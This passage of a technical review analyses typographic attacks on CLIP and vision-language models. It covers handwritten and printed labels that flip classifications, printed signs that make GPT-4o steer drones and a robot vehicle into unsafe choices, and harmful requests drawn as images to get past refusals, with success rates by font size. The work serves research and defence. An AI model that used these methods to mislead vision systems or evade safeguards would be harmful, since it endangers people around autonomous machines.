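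| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.70 | 51.70 | 61.76 | 52.87 |

Putting everything in capitals changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points, as the normalisation view predicts. Putting only the correct answer in capitals raised accuracy by 2.5 to 15.3 points. This fits the retention view, since the models must have retained case for it to affect their answers when it set one option apart.

The experimenters had to know the correct answer to capitalise it, so in effect they gave the model a hint. The gains therefore don't mean that capitals make a model more capable. When the correct answer was in lower case and everything else was in capitals, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 4.3 points, so the models seem to favour capitals specifically rather than whichever option looks different. Capitalising one wrong option would test this more directly, and accuracy should fall if they do.

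Alternating case on the correct answer lowered accuracy in five of the seven models. The largest loss was on ARC, where Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 72.65% to 41.88%. All the ARC scores are multiples of 1/117, so the test apparently had 117 questions and the model answered 36 fewer correctly. No pattern put the whole text in alternating case, so the study can't distinguish trouble reading such text from a tendency to avoid answers that look like mistakes.

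### Whether extra tokens explain the extra attention

Capitals and alternating case often split a word into more tokens, and attention summed over the target's tokens grows with their number. If a model gives equal attention to every token in a 200-token text, a 5-token target receives 2.5% of the attention. If a change of case splits that target into 8 tokens, it receives 8/203, or 3.9%, although no single token receives more attention than before.

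In Qwen2.5-7B, capitalising the target added about 2.7 tokens to the average text, and alternating case added about 9. With equal attention to every token, these extra tokens would account for the whole rise in attention with capitals if the targets averaged about 5 tokens, and with alternating case if they averaged about 12. Dillitzer and colleagues don't report the targets' lengths. Their detailed protocol sums attention over the target's tokens, but their main text defines it as a mean, which would largely remove the effect of token count.

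They argue against the token explanation by comparing two patterns with an alternating-case target. The token count rose by 10.82% when the rest of the text was in capitals and by only 4.36% when it was in lower case, but attention on the target rose by similar amounts (2.44 and 2.75 points). However, most of the extra tokens in the first pattern came from the rest of the text. A lower-case target among capitals already added 6.42%, which leaves 4.40% for the alternating-case target, almost the same as in the second pattern. The similar gains in attention are therefore consistent with the token explanation.

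A better control was a subset of 500 short sentences in which changing the case did not add tokens. Capitals still raised attention on the target by 0.54 points, and alternating case raised it by 2.35. Dillitzer and colleagues write that the token IDs were also unchanged, but this can't be right, because identical input could not have changed the model's attention. They probably mean that the number of tokens stayed the same. If so, this is good evidence that case itself affects attention, though the effect of capitals is much smaller than on the main tests.

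### Attention and influence on the answer

Attention did not reliably predict accuracy. Alternating case drew more attention to the correct answer than capitals did, but it usually lowered accuracy, while capitals raised it. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that alternating case draws so much attention that the model neglects the rest of the text. This seems unlikely to be the main cause, since capitals drew nearly as much attention away from the rest without lowering accuracy.

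Results on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, raise another doubt. Capitalising the whole text raised attention on the answer about as much as capitalising the answer alone, so the answer did not need to stand out from its surroundings to gain attention. In Qwen2.5-7B, attention rose from 2.9% to 5.5% with the whole text capitalised and to 5.6% with only the answer capitalised. The other six models showed the same pattern. Word overlap with the correct answer improved by only about 2 points in both conditions.

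In a programming test, Qwen2.5-7B solved 11.9% of the problems with their usual letter case and 17.0% with the target in capitals. Dillitzer and colleagues take this as evidence that attention to the target improves the code. But the model also solved 17.0% when the whole prompt was in lower case, even though that hardly changed its attention to the target.

The clearest sign that models retain case came from a simpler task, in which Qwen2.5-7B was shown the 500 short sentences and asked which single word had received its "primary focus". It named the target in 12.6% of the sentences in ordinary case, 93.0% when only the target was in capitals, and 10.8% when the whole sentence was in capitals. The model could not have picked the capitalized target so often if it had discarded case, but it may have done so without any insight into its own attention, by guessing that the question was about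 the word that stood out.

### Reasoning models

Dillitzer and colleagues found that letter case had almost no effect in the two reasoning models, and suggest that the thinking phase filters it out. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, even alternating case raised attention on the target by only 0.23 points. However, they measured attention before the model began to think, so thinking can't have caused the difference.

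The effect may be proportionally as strong in Qwen3-4B-Thinking as in Qwen2.5-7B. On ARC, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's attention to the target rose by about two thirds, from 0.6% in the usual letter case to 1.0% in alternating case. Qwen2.5-7B's rose by about the same proportion, from 6.1% to 10.4%. The estimate for Qwen3-4B-Thinking is imprecise because its percentages are small and rounded.

The accuracy results are no more informative about whether case matters, because both reasoning models scored below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 3.74% and gpt-oss-20B scored 0.33%. The models probably reached their output limit before giving an answer, or the scoring program failed to find it.

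### Case in the prompt and attention to the image

To test the VLMs, Dillitzer and colleagues used photographs in which a box marks an object. They prompted the models with a sentence containing the object's name and changed only the sentence's case. Averaged over models and case patterns, the share of image attention inside the box rose by 1.55 points, a relative increase of 23%. Total attention to the image fell by 12%. They note that this fall may partly explain the increase, because an object can take up a larger share of a smaller total.

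The average conceals large differences between models:

| Typed prompt | Qwen3-VL-4B, share inside box | Qwen3-VL-4B, total on image | Gemma 3 4B, share inside box | Gemma 3 4B, total on image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | +1.88 points | −29.0% | +1.61 points | −8.9% |
| Name in capitals, rest in lower case | +0.68 points | −18.8% | +1.69 points | −5.2% |
| Name in lower case, rest in capitals | +1.77 points | +7.0% | +0.57 points | −2.6% |
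| Name in alternating case, rest in capitals | +1.90 points | −27.3% | +6.23 points | −26.4% |

In Qwen3-VL-4B, the share of attention inside the object's box rose most when the rest of the sentence was in capitals, whatever the case of the object's name. Writing only the name in capitals, as in "DOG" in a lower-case sentence, had the smallest effect of the four patterns, although it should have drawn attention to the dog if capitals acted as emphasis.

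Total attention to the image fell slightly more in the two reasoning VLMs (14.9% and 12.9% on average) than in the other two (11.2% and 10.6%), the reverse of the pattern in text. With only two models of each kind, the difference may be due to chance. Dillitzer and colleagues don't report whether the VLMs described the objects differently, so the practical effect of these shifts is unknown.

### Case in CLIP's text queries

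People also use CLIP to search image collections with typed queries. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) had seven CLIP-type models rank about a million video frames for each of 190 queries, then made small changes to the queries and compared the new rankings with the old ones. With most of the models, the upper-case and lower-case versions of a query gave identical rankings.

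A model can give identical rankings without learned robustness if its tokeniser converts every query to lower case. Tran and Rossetto don't say which models gave identical rankings, but five of the seven are English models of the standard CLIP design, which normally use CLIP's lower-casing tokeniser. The text encoders of the other two are XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, and Llama 3. The standard tokenisers of both preserve case, so these are probably the only two models in the study whose rankings could depend on it.

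Tran and Rossetto nevertheless name case, along with punctuation, as a change to which CLIP overreacts. They base this on a "brittleness" index:

*B* = log (*R* × *D* / *d*)

Here *R* measures how much the two rankings differ, *D* is the average distance between the vectors of different queries, and *d* is the distance between the two versions of the same query. For a model that lower-cases its input, *R* and *d* are both zero when only case changes, so the index is undefined and any overreaction to case must come from the models that preserve case.

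A high value also doesn't mean that the search results changed much. If *D* is 0.5, a change of case with *R* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.001 gives an index of 3.2, using natural logarithms. A paraphrase with *R* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.2 gives only 0.56, although it changes the ranking far more. Tran and Rossetto found that paraphrases and shortened queries changed the rankings most. Typing a query in capitals is therefore a minor concern for most of these models, but its wording matters a good deal.

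### Case in the image

In the early study *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Miller Noever (2021) put misleading labels on pictures and checked how CLIP classified them. On a photograph of a Model T Ford, a small "bike" label lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its first choice, while larger labels such as "oxcart" changed that choice. The researchers also tried capitals and decorated lettering in some labels and reported no "significant effect".

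They based this on a few individual images and ran no statistical test. A label in capitals is also larger than the same label in lower case at the same font size, and size mattered in their examples. In another example, they drew a word in capitals with pictures inside the letters, and CLIP recognised neither the word nor the pictures. They changed the case and the decoration together, so this failure can't be attributed to capitals.

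No published experiment seems to compare upper, lower and alternating case in images while holding letter size constant. The nearest results leave case out or combine it with other changes. Baek and colleagues looked for attention heads that respond to particular characters, but used only digits and the letters a to z. In *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, Agrawal and Dehaene (2024) trained a small image classifier to recognise 1,000 written English words and 1,000 kinds of object. The classifier identified 87.5% of test words that varied in case, font, position and size. A network can evidently learn to recognise words despite these changes when trained to do so, but because the figure covers all four changes together, it doesn't show how much difficulty case adds.

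VLMs must retain some information about case, since they can reproduce it. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Optical Character Recognition in Dynamic Video Environments* (2025) describes an example in which two traditional OCR programs lost a text's capitalisation and spacing, while the VLMs kept them. Correct capitals in a transcript are weak evidence of this, however, because a language model can often infer them from grammar. Text with capitals in unpredictable places would be a better test.

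### How human readers handle case

Human readers seem to discard case quickly when they know the word. In a common experiment, people decide whether a string of letters is a word just after another string flashes very briefly. *Perceptual Contiguity Does Not Modulate Matched-Case Identity-Priming Effects in Lexical Decision* recounts a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which people recognised "TABLE" about equally fast after "table" and after "TABLE". But with made-up strings, they responded faster to "SUGLE" after "SUGLE" than after "sugle".

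*Phonological-Lexical Feedback during Early Abstract Encoding* describes experiments by Perea and colleagues, who found the same result for words that look alike in lowercase and uppercase, such as "kiss" and "KISS", and for words that don't, such as "real" and "REAL". Similar letter shapes therefore don't explain the result for real words. Readers must connect the two forms through what they know about letters and words.

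The evidence from brain scans is more mixed. In *The effect of case and font style on English letter representation*, Ismail-Beigi, Chun and Xu (2026) showed people single letters. At their natural sizes, capitals produced stronger responses than lower-case letters in the first two visual areas of the brain. This difference disappeared in a second experiment that equalised average letter size. In both experiments, however, different capitals produced more distinct patterns of activity in several areas than different lower-case letters did. Neither case nor font had much effect in the visual word form area, a region that specialises in written words.

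Wimmer, Ludersdorfer and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Experience Shapes Orthographic Representations in the Visual Word Form Area*, did find an effect of case in that region. They used German, which capitalises all nouns, and changed the case of the first letter of nouns, adjectives and adverbs. The region responded more strongly to words in an unfamiliar case. Single letters have no usual case, which may explain the difference between the two studies. Even people's representations of words seem to retain some information about the case in which they usually see them.

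### A probe trained on one case and tested on the other

The missing experiment for vision encoders is to render the same few hundred words in lower case and in capitals. At each layer, researchers would train a probe to identify the word from lower-case images and test it on capitals, then do the reverse. The existing layer-by-layer probes can't show whether identification carries over between cases, because Karki and colleagues drew their words in lower case.

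Rajalingham, Kar and colleagues (2020) used a similar method in monkeys that had never learned to read. In *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, they recorded neurons and trained linear classifiers, which work like probes, to recognise letters from that activity. They varied case and size but trained each classifier on a mixture of all the variations, so their results have the same limitation as those from mixed-font probes.

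Letter size is harder to control. In Arial, a lower-case "x" is about 72% as tall as a capital. Drawing the lower-case words 1.38 times larger makes the "x" as tall as a capital, but letters such as "b" and "d" then stand well above the capitals, so no single scale matches every letter. Training the probe on lower-case words in a wide range of sizes would prevent it from relying on size, and the test could then use capitals within the same range.

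The choice of words matters too. An encoder that only compares shapes could link "kiss" with "KISS" but would struggle with "real" and "REAL". Made-up strings such as "sugle" would show whether the link depends on knowing the word, as it seems to in people. As in the test proposed for fonts, a second probe would try to tell capitals from lower case on new words. The views predict these results in the late layers:

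| Test | Normalisation view | Retention view | Familiarity view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probe trained on lower case, tested on capitals | Almost no loss | Clear loss, although a probe trained on capitals does well | Little loss, since both are common |
| The same probe tested on alternating case | Almost no loss | Clear loss | Clear loss, and a probe trained on alternating case also does poorly |
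| "real" compared with "kiss" | Equally good | "real" does worse | Equally good if both words are common |
| Case probe on new words | Near chance | Well above chance | No clear prediction |

If the probe were less accurate on capitalised images, researchers could look for the reason by subtracting the average vector of all the capitalised images from each of them, and doing the same for the lower-case images. If the probe's accuracy then recovered, case would only be shifting every word's vector by the same amount; otherwise, it would be changing how the encoder represents each word.

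CLIP is the encoder most likely to normalise case, because its captions are lower-cased, so training pulls images of "STOP" and "stop" towards the same vector. DINO, which has no captions, would be a useful comparison.

The experiment on answers would repeat the typed patterns in images. VLMs would receive multiple-choice questions as pictures, with either the correct option or a wrong one in capitals or alternating case. Alternating case makes the tokeniser break up a typed word, but in an image "RuNnInG" covers about as many patches as "RUNNING" does. If a model avoided options in alternating case only when they were typed, tokenisation would be the likely cause. If it also avoided them in images, the rarity of such text would be a better explanation.

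## What makes typographic attacks succeed

OpenAI researchers found in 2021 that a word attached to an object can change how CLIP classifies it. The effect could come from the word's meaning, its spelling, or its appearance, such as its size and colour. If meaning or spelling is responsible, a handwritten word should work about as well as a printed one, provided the model can read both.

### Handwritten labels on everyday objects

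Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly in *SCAM*. Nine people, each with a different phone, photographed objects in homes, shops and streets, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten English word. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases.

They also made two edited versions of every photograph. In the clean version, they covered the writing with the note's colour, leaving the note blank. In the printed version, they replaced the handwriting with the same word in the font Roboto, in the original ink colour. The note is in both the clean and handwritten versions, so any difference between them must come from the writing.

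*SCAM* tested 99 CLIP-type models. Each model compared the photograph with captions for the object and captions for the written word, and the closer match counted as its answer. *SCAM* also gave 12 VLMs the same choice as a typed question with two options. Guessing would score 50% in both tests. The 2026 journal version adds that the order of the options was random and that fewer than 1% of the VLMs' replies were in the wrong format.

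Nearly all the models did well on the clean photographs. Handwritten text lowered the accuracy of the CLIP-type models by 26 points on average, and text in the Roboto font lowered it by 36.

### One model in detail

OpenAI's RN50 is a CLIP model whose image encoder is a ResNet, an older design than the vision transformer. It correctly classified 97.76% of the clean photographs (about 1,135), 36.61% of those with handwritten words (about 425) and 22.39% of those with printed words (about 260). The only wrong option was the written word, so handwriting must have switched at least 710 answers from the object to the word. Scores well below 50% also mean that the word usually influenced the answer more than the object did.

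The captions are the same for all three versions, so the whole change comes from the image vector. A small shift in that vector is enough. With two captions *a* and *b*, CLIP's probability for *b* is

*P*(*b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s* [cos(*x*, *b*) − cos(*x*, *a*)]))

where *x* is the image vector and *s* is the multiplier from training. Westerhoff and colleagues illustrate the test with a clock beside a note that reads "taxi", for which a model gives "taxi" a probability of 87.6%. If *s* is 100, the cosine for "taxi" has to be only 0.02 higher than the cosine for "clock" to produce that result.

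RN50 evidently reads the notes, but it may only match their letters to the caption with the same spelling. OpenAI's "meow" attack is better evidence that a model responds to a word's meaning, because the written word wasn't one of the options.

### Encoders that barely read

A model that can't read should be immune to attacks that depend on reading. *SCAM* includes results for seven models whose names show that they processed only 128 million image–caption samples in training. Their accuracy on clean photographs was 88 to 91%. When the photographs contained handwriting, one model's accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points and the other six improved slightly. Park and colleagues found that CLIP's reading ability stays near zero until training reaches about 200 million samples, so these seven models probably hadn't learned to read.

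The choice of training images matters too. Several of the models have the same encoder design and saw about a billion samples each, from different selections of one large web collection. The model trained on the unfiltered collection scored 88.72% on the handwritten photographs, while the model trained on pairs whose image and caption OpenAI's CLIP had rated as similar scored 71.15%. Lin and colleagues showed that CLIP gives higher ratings to images that contain their own captions, so this filter favors pairs that train a model to read text in images.

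### Patch size and resolution

Westerhoff and colleagues report that encoders with smaller patches are generally more vulnerable. Their comparison mixes models of very different sizes, and the largest, which has 14-pixel patches, did better than several smaller ones. The full results allow a closer comparison, because six training collections were each used for two encoders of the same size, one with 32-pixel patches and one with 16-pixel patches. These are their scores on the handwritten photographs, in per cent:

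| Training data | 32-pixel patches | 16-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 60.81 | 39.71 |
| LAION-2B | 74.68 | 69.16 |
| LAION-400M | 63.48 | 68.91 |
| DataComp XL | 79.33 | 68.39 |
| MetaCLIP 400M | 77.00 | 58.66 |
| MetaCLIP, full collection | 79.93 | 60.81 |

The encoder with smaller patches was more vulnerable in five of the six pairs. A likely reason is that it reads small writing better. A note that takes up a fifth of a photograph's width is about 45 pixels wide after the photograph is resized to 224 pixels. A five-letter word that fills the note has about 9 pixels per letter, so a 32-pixel patch holds three or four letters and a 16-pixel patch holds fewer than two.

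Results are mixed for higher resolution, which should have the same effect because it also puts more patches on each letter. Raising the input width from 224 to 336 pixels lowered the score of OpenAI's largest encoder from 40.14% to 33.85%. For a SigLIP encoder (a later model of CLIP's type), raising it from 224 to 512 pixels increased the score from 81.40% to 85.70%. More detail makes both the object and the word clearer, and which benefits more may depend on the training.

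Accuracy also fell as the note took up more of the photograph. Larger notes usually have larger writing, but they may also appear with smaller or more distant objects, so this trend doesn't isolate the effect of letter size.

### What handwriting and print share

The table shows how well the results for handwriting and print match on individual photographs. It gives the average number of photographs in each group, excluding CLIP-type models that scored below 90% on the clean versions.

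| Versions in which the attack succeeds | CLIP-type models | VLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 648 | 741 |
| Printed only | 154 | 96 |
| Handwritten only | 18 | 124 |
| Both | 341 | 201 |

When handwriting misled a CLIP-type model, print also misled it in 95% of cases. The two versions had the same outcome for 85% of the photographs, compared with about 53% expected if the outcomes were unrelated. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that researchers can substitute printed attacks for handwritten ones. The substitution is less reliable for VLMs, where print succeeded in only 62% of the cases where handwriting did.

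The large overlap is good evidence for the normalisation view, since many people's scrawled handwriting and one clean font have little in common besides the words. It isn't conclusive, because both versions show the same object, word and note. Some objects are hard to recognise and some words are more misleading than others, which would produce overlap even if the model kept every detail of the lettering.

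The familiarity view explains why print was more effective against CLIP-type models. Roboto is probably easier for them to read than handwriting on a note, so they recognize more of the words. But this doesn't explain the results for VLMs, several of which scored lower on handwritten text. Gemma 3 12B scored 64.80% on the printed photographs and 52.02% on the handwritten ones.

That difference could support the retention view if Gemma reads both versions correctly and gives handwriting more weight. However, the printed words may also differ from the handwritten ones in size or thickness, and Westerhoff and colleagues don't report transcripts. If each model transcribed the notes, the comparison could be limited to words that it reads correctly in both versions. If handwriting still misled Gemma more often when the letters were equally large, legibility could no longer explain the difference.

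### How much depends on the language model

A VLM's language model can weigh the written word against the rest of the image. These are some of the VLMs' scores, in per cent:

| Model | Clean | Handwritten | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.50 | 58.43 | 61.45 |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.88 | 58.00 | 55.42 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 98.97 | 84.85 | 85.11 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.24 | 58.05 | 64.80 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.14 | 52.02 | 64.80 |
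| Gemma 3 27B | 97.42 | 81.67 | 83.65 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.88 | 71.01 | 74.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31 | 91.13 | 90.28 |
| GPT-4o | 99.48 | 96.82 | 94.58 |

The largest LLaVA and Gemma models were far less vulnerable than the smaller ones, but the middle model in each family did no better than the smallest on handwriting. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA also uses a language model from a different family, so size may not be the only cause. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, did worse than both the 34-billion LLaVA and the 27-billion Gemma.

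The three LLaVA models use the same OpenAI vision encoder, which scored 33.85% by itself. Unless training changed the encoder much, its vectors must still contain enough information about the object for a language model to answer correctly 85% of the time.

In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found the same in CLIP's own output. They printed wrong category names on 500 photographs and first had CLIP choose between a caption for the object and a caption for the printed name. They then added captions that described both, such as "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on it". Accuracy rose by about 30 points in a smaller CLIP model and 58 in a larger one. CLIP's vector had therefore represented both the object and the word, but neither of the original captions described both.

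A robust encoder alone may not make a VLM robust. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA 1.5 7B with a CLIP-type encoder that by itself had scored 74.76% on the handwritten photographs. The new model scored 45.48% on them, compared with 54.69% for the original. It also scored lower on the clean photographs (89.66%, compared with 97.16%), so the new encoder may simply have been a poor fit for training settings designed for the old one.

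Reading ability seems to affect VLMs differently from encoders. An encoder that can't read is immune to typographic attacks, but larger LLaVA models read better than smaller ones and were less vulnerable. Westerhoff and colleagues note that Kimura and colleagues found the opposite in other VLMs, where models that read better were easier to mislead. A model has to read a word to be misled by it, but one that reads well may also be better at recognising that the word is only a label.

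### The same lettering with different words

The opposite approach is to keep the lettering constant and change the word. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, printed each of 579 one-word category names on 30,940 photographs that a CLIP-type model had classified correctly. The lettering was always yellow and in the same eight places. Some words made the model choose the printed category for fewer than 5% of the photographs, and others for more than 20%. Colour and placement therefore can't explain this variation, but the words also differ in length and probably in how well the model reads them.

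The attack succeeded more often when CLIP's vector for the word was similar to its vector for the photograph. Some effective pairs were related in meaning, such as a baseball and "ballplayer". Others reflected quirks of the model, such as a pizza and "sidewinder", a kind of snake.

This doesn't necessarily mean that related words have a stronger effect on the image vector. An attack has to overcome the original difference between the two captions:

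*g* = cos(*x*, *object*) − cos(*x*, *written word*)

Suppose a photograph of a junco, a small bird, has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "junco", 0.27 with "robin" and 0.12 with "forklift". If writing any word on the photograph raises that word's similarity by 0.10 relative to that of "junco", an attack with "robin" succeeds because the gap was only 0.03, while one with "forklift" fails because the gap was 0.18.

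Wang and colleagues also tested the words on InstructBLIP, a VLM with a similar encoder, by printing them in black above each photograph and asking the model to choose between the object and the printed word. Random words lowered its accuracy from 62% to 49%, and words that CLIP rated as similar lowered it from 63% to 39%. On the original photographs, the similar options were no harder than the random ones, so the additional loss must come from the printing. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was not far above chance to begin with, and only the 39% is clearly below it.

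### Size, opacity, colour and position

In an earlier experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the lettering used to attack two VLMs, LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP. The models had to identify colours, identify and count objects, and answer common-sense questions about images with a wrong answer printed on them. The tests covered five font sizes from 3 to 15 pixels, several opacity levels, 24 colours and 16 positions.

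Larger and more opaque words lowered accuracy more. Letters only 6 pixels high still lowered accuracy on objects by 11 points, and very faint letters lowered it by 16.6 points. The attack worked in every colour and position tested. With white letters 15 pixels high, LLaVA's accuracy on objects fell from 97.8% to 35.6%, and InstructBLIP's fell from 97.8% to 66.4%.

Opacity determines how much of the background shows through:

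*colour seen* = *a* × *text colour* + (1 − *a*) × *background colour*

At *a* = 0.25, white letters (255) on mid-grey (128) appear at about 160, a contrast ratio of 1.5. Faint and tiny words may therefore do less harm simply because the models can't always read them. The experiment didn't measure transcription, so it can't show whether the models respond more to one legible style than to another. Both models are also now old.

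### A threshold for legibility

If legibility is all that matters, success should rise steeply at the size where a model begins to read and then level off. If a model gives more weight to larger text, success should keep rising after that. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, tested 12 font sizes on a different kind of attack, in which the image contains a harmful request and the attack succeeds if the model complies. They drew 1,000 requests in black sans-serif type on white images 1,024 pixels wide, and GPT-4o judged the replies. Success rates in per cent:

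| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| 8 pixels | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| 10 pixels | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| 12 pixels | 7.0 | 18.8 | 75.5 | 42.7 |
| 20 pixels | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| 28 pixels | 5.7 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 46.0 |
| Typed text | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |

The rates climb steeply up to about 10 pixels and then change little. This is close to 9 pixels, the smallest size at which Zhong and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B could transcribe the clearest fonts. Most of the differences above 10 pixels could be due to chance, since a rate of 74% measured on 1,000 requests has a margin of error of nearly 3 points. When Balakrishnan and colleagues retested plain 20-pixel images as the baseline for another experiment, Qwen3-VL-4B's rate was 43.4% instead of 48.2%.

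The model's ability to read the text has little effect on the level at which the rates settle. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of the typed requests but with at most 7.7% of those shown as images, even in large, clear type, so it must have refused many requests that it could read.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also compared each image with its original text, using two separate models that turn both into vectors. For vectors of length 1, the distance *d* they report is related to the cosine by

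*d*² = 2 − 2 cos(*image*, *text*)

With JinaCLIP, one of the two embedding models, the average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels (cosine similarity rose from about 0.20 to 0.41). Across the 12 sizes, the correlation between distance and attack success for the four target models was between −0.71 and −0.80 with JinaCLIP and between −0.81 and −0.93 with Qwen3-VL-Embedding. The paper concludes that distance reliably predicts attack success.

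With JinaCLIP, this result depends heavily on the two smallest sizes. Between 10 and 28 pixels, the distance kept falling while success stayed about level. Over those ten sizes, the correlations are about +0.2 for GPT-4o, +0.8 for Claude, −0.1 for Mistral and −0.6 for Qwen. JinaCLIP's distance can therefore indicate whether text is too small to read, but it is of little use for predicting which readable text will succeed.

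The effects of altering the image at 20 pixels also fit a legibility threshold. Inverting the colours changed success by less than a percentage point for every model. Heavy blur lowered it from 18.0% to 0.7% for Claude and from 74.5% to 26.7% for Mistral. Rotating the text by 90 degrees left the letters just as large and sharp, but success still fell from 18.0% to 9.2% for Claude, from 74.5% to 39.9% for Mistral and from 43.4% to 18.2% for Qwen. On the familiarity view, this happened because sideways text is rare in training data. But there are no transcripts for these images either, so it is also possible that the models read the rotated requests and refused them more often.

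### Printed signs and machines that move

Experiments with signs provide the best candidate for a real effect of appearance. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz et al., 2025) tested whether a sign in a camera's view could change the decisions of GPT-4o and InternVL, an open VLM, when they guide drones and vehicles. On images not used to design the signs, GPT-4o made the decision the sign called for in 71% of drone landings, 82% of driving scenes and 91% of tasks in which a drone had to identify a vehicle. Without a sign, it made those decisions in 0 to 2% of cases. InternVL made them in 51 to 67% of cases with a sign and 15 to 33% without one.

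One experiment tested printed signs on a small robot vehicle with an obstacle in front of it. GPT-4o chose to drive forward in about 4% of the photographs without a sign, 88% with a sign on the obstacle and 93% with one beside it. One of its explanations mentioned both the sign and the risk of a collision, yet it still chose to move. That error came from treating the sign as a reliable instruction, rather than from misreading it or missing the danger.

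Burbano and colleagues then separated the choice of words from the look of the sign. In one condition, they used poorly chosen words and adjusted the look for the greatest effect. In another, they used well-chosen words in a plain style such as black and white. The success rates in per cent were:

| Task and model | Poor words, adjusted look | Good words, plain look | Good words, adjusted look |
|---|---|---|---|
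| Landing, GPT-4o | 6.30 | 25.50 | 72.75 |
| Landing, InternVL | 26.00 | 58.75 | 66.43 |
| Identifying a vehicle, GPT-4o | 0.00 | 86.54 | 92.00 |
| Identifying a vehicle, InternVL | 40.52 | 84.85 | 92.50 |
| Driving, GPT-4o | 58.33 | 66.15 | 84.23 |
| Driving, InternVL | 43.13 | 50.62 | 55.21 |

The wording mattered more than the appearance in every row. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a Spanish-English mix also changed driving decisions. Burbano and colleagues show only single examples of these signs, but the examples are good evidence that meaning matters, since the foreign words neither look like the English answer nor share its spelling.

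Adjusting the look added 5 to 8 points in four of the rows, 18 in another and 47 in GPT-4o's drone landings. This could mean that GPT-4o gives more weight to some colours even when it reads all of them, or that a plain sign on a distant roof is hard to read or easy to overlook. Part of the gain may also come from the words, because the plain-look condition used every phrase on the list, while the full attack could use the best one. Asking GPT-4o to transcribe the same phrase in both colour schemes would show whether it reads the plain sign.

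### Two texts in the same letters

In most of these experiments, the image has one misleading text. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) used a font that draws two texts in the same place. Thin, sharp outlines form one text, and soft shading forms the other. Six models and ten people transcribed 300 such images at two sizes. The table gives the share of texts they read without error.

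| Image size and text | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| 512 pixels, outlined text | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
| 512 pixels, shaded text | 96.3% | 0.0–1.0% |
| 64 pixels, outlined text | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 64 pixels, shaded text | 98.7% | 93.7–100.0% |

At 512 pixels, models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash read the outlined text almost as well as people did but missed nearly all of the shaded text. A prompt that described both layers and explained how to read each one made almost no difference. With this prompt, the Gemini models usually gave two texts, but the second was almost always wrong and often unrelated to the shaded words.

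Shrinking the images to 64 pixels removed the thin outlines, and the same models then read the shaded text almost perfectly, so the shapes of the shaded letters are not themselves the problem. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that the models may prioritize fine detail when an image contains both fine and coarse shapes.

The look of lettering can thus decide which of two words a model reads, even when people can read both. This effect is much larger than any difference between ordinary fonts, but it changes which words the model reads rather than how much weight it gives to words it has read. The outlines may not be the cause, however. İncidelen and colleagues didn't show the models the shaded text alone at 512 pixels, where its large blurred letters might be hard for them to read even with nothing on top.

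## Defences against typographic attacks and their costs

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) tries to keep written words from misleading CLIP by finding the attention heads in the vision encoder that carry those words into the output and switching them off. It did this in five CLIP models without retraining them.

These encoders process one extra vector, the class token, alongside the patch vectors. Attention heads add information from the patches to the class token at every layer, and its final state becomes the summary vector that CLIP compares with captions. Information about a word in the patches can therefore affect the classification only if it reaches the class token.

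### How Dyslexify chooses the heads

Hufe and colleagues printed the name of a wrong category on each photograph in ImageNet-100, a set drawn from 100 ImageNet categories. At every layer, they trained one probe to identify the object from the class token and another to identify the printed word. Accuracy on objects rose gradually through the network. Accuracy on words stayed low in the first half, rose sharply in the second and passed 99% at the last layer in every model. The gains came after attention layers, so they searched the attention heads for the source.

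They then printed text at the bottom of 10,000 other photographs and measured how much of each head's attention it received. If *αⱼ* is the weight that the class token gives to patch *j*, the score for one photograph is

*T* = (sum of *αⱼ* over the patches with text) / (sum of *αⱼ* over all patches)

The head's total score is the sum of its scores for each photograph. These scores exclude the class token's weight on itself, so a head that puts 0.5 on the class token, 0.2 on the text and 0.3 on the rest of the image scores 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, for that photograph. In ViT-B, the smallest model, a few heads in the second half of the network scored more than two standard deviations above the average.

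A head could also score high by always attending to the bottom of the image, whatever is there. The selection procedure guards against this by testing the effect of each head, starting with the highest score:

1. Set the head's contribution to the class token to zero, and leave the patch vectors alone.
2. Measure accuracy on the ordinary photographs and on the copies with printed words.
3. If accuracy on the copies has not improved, switch the head back on and try the next one.
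4. If it has improved, leave the head off, unless ordinary accuracy is now a full point or more below the original. In that case, stop.

The search also ends after ten heads in a row bring no improvement. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after. The last column is for IIIT5K, a reading test in which the model matches an image of a word to the right entry in a short list.

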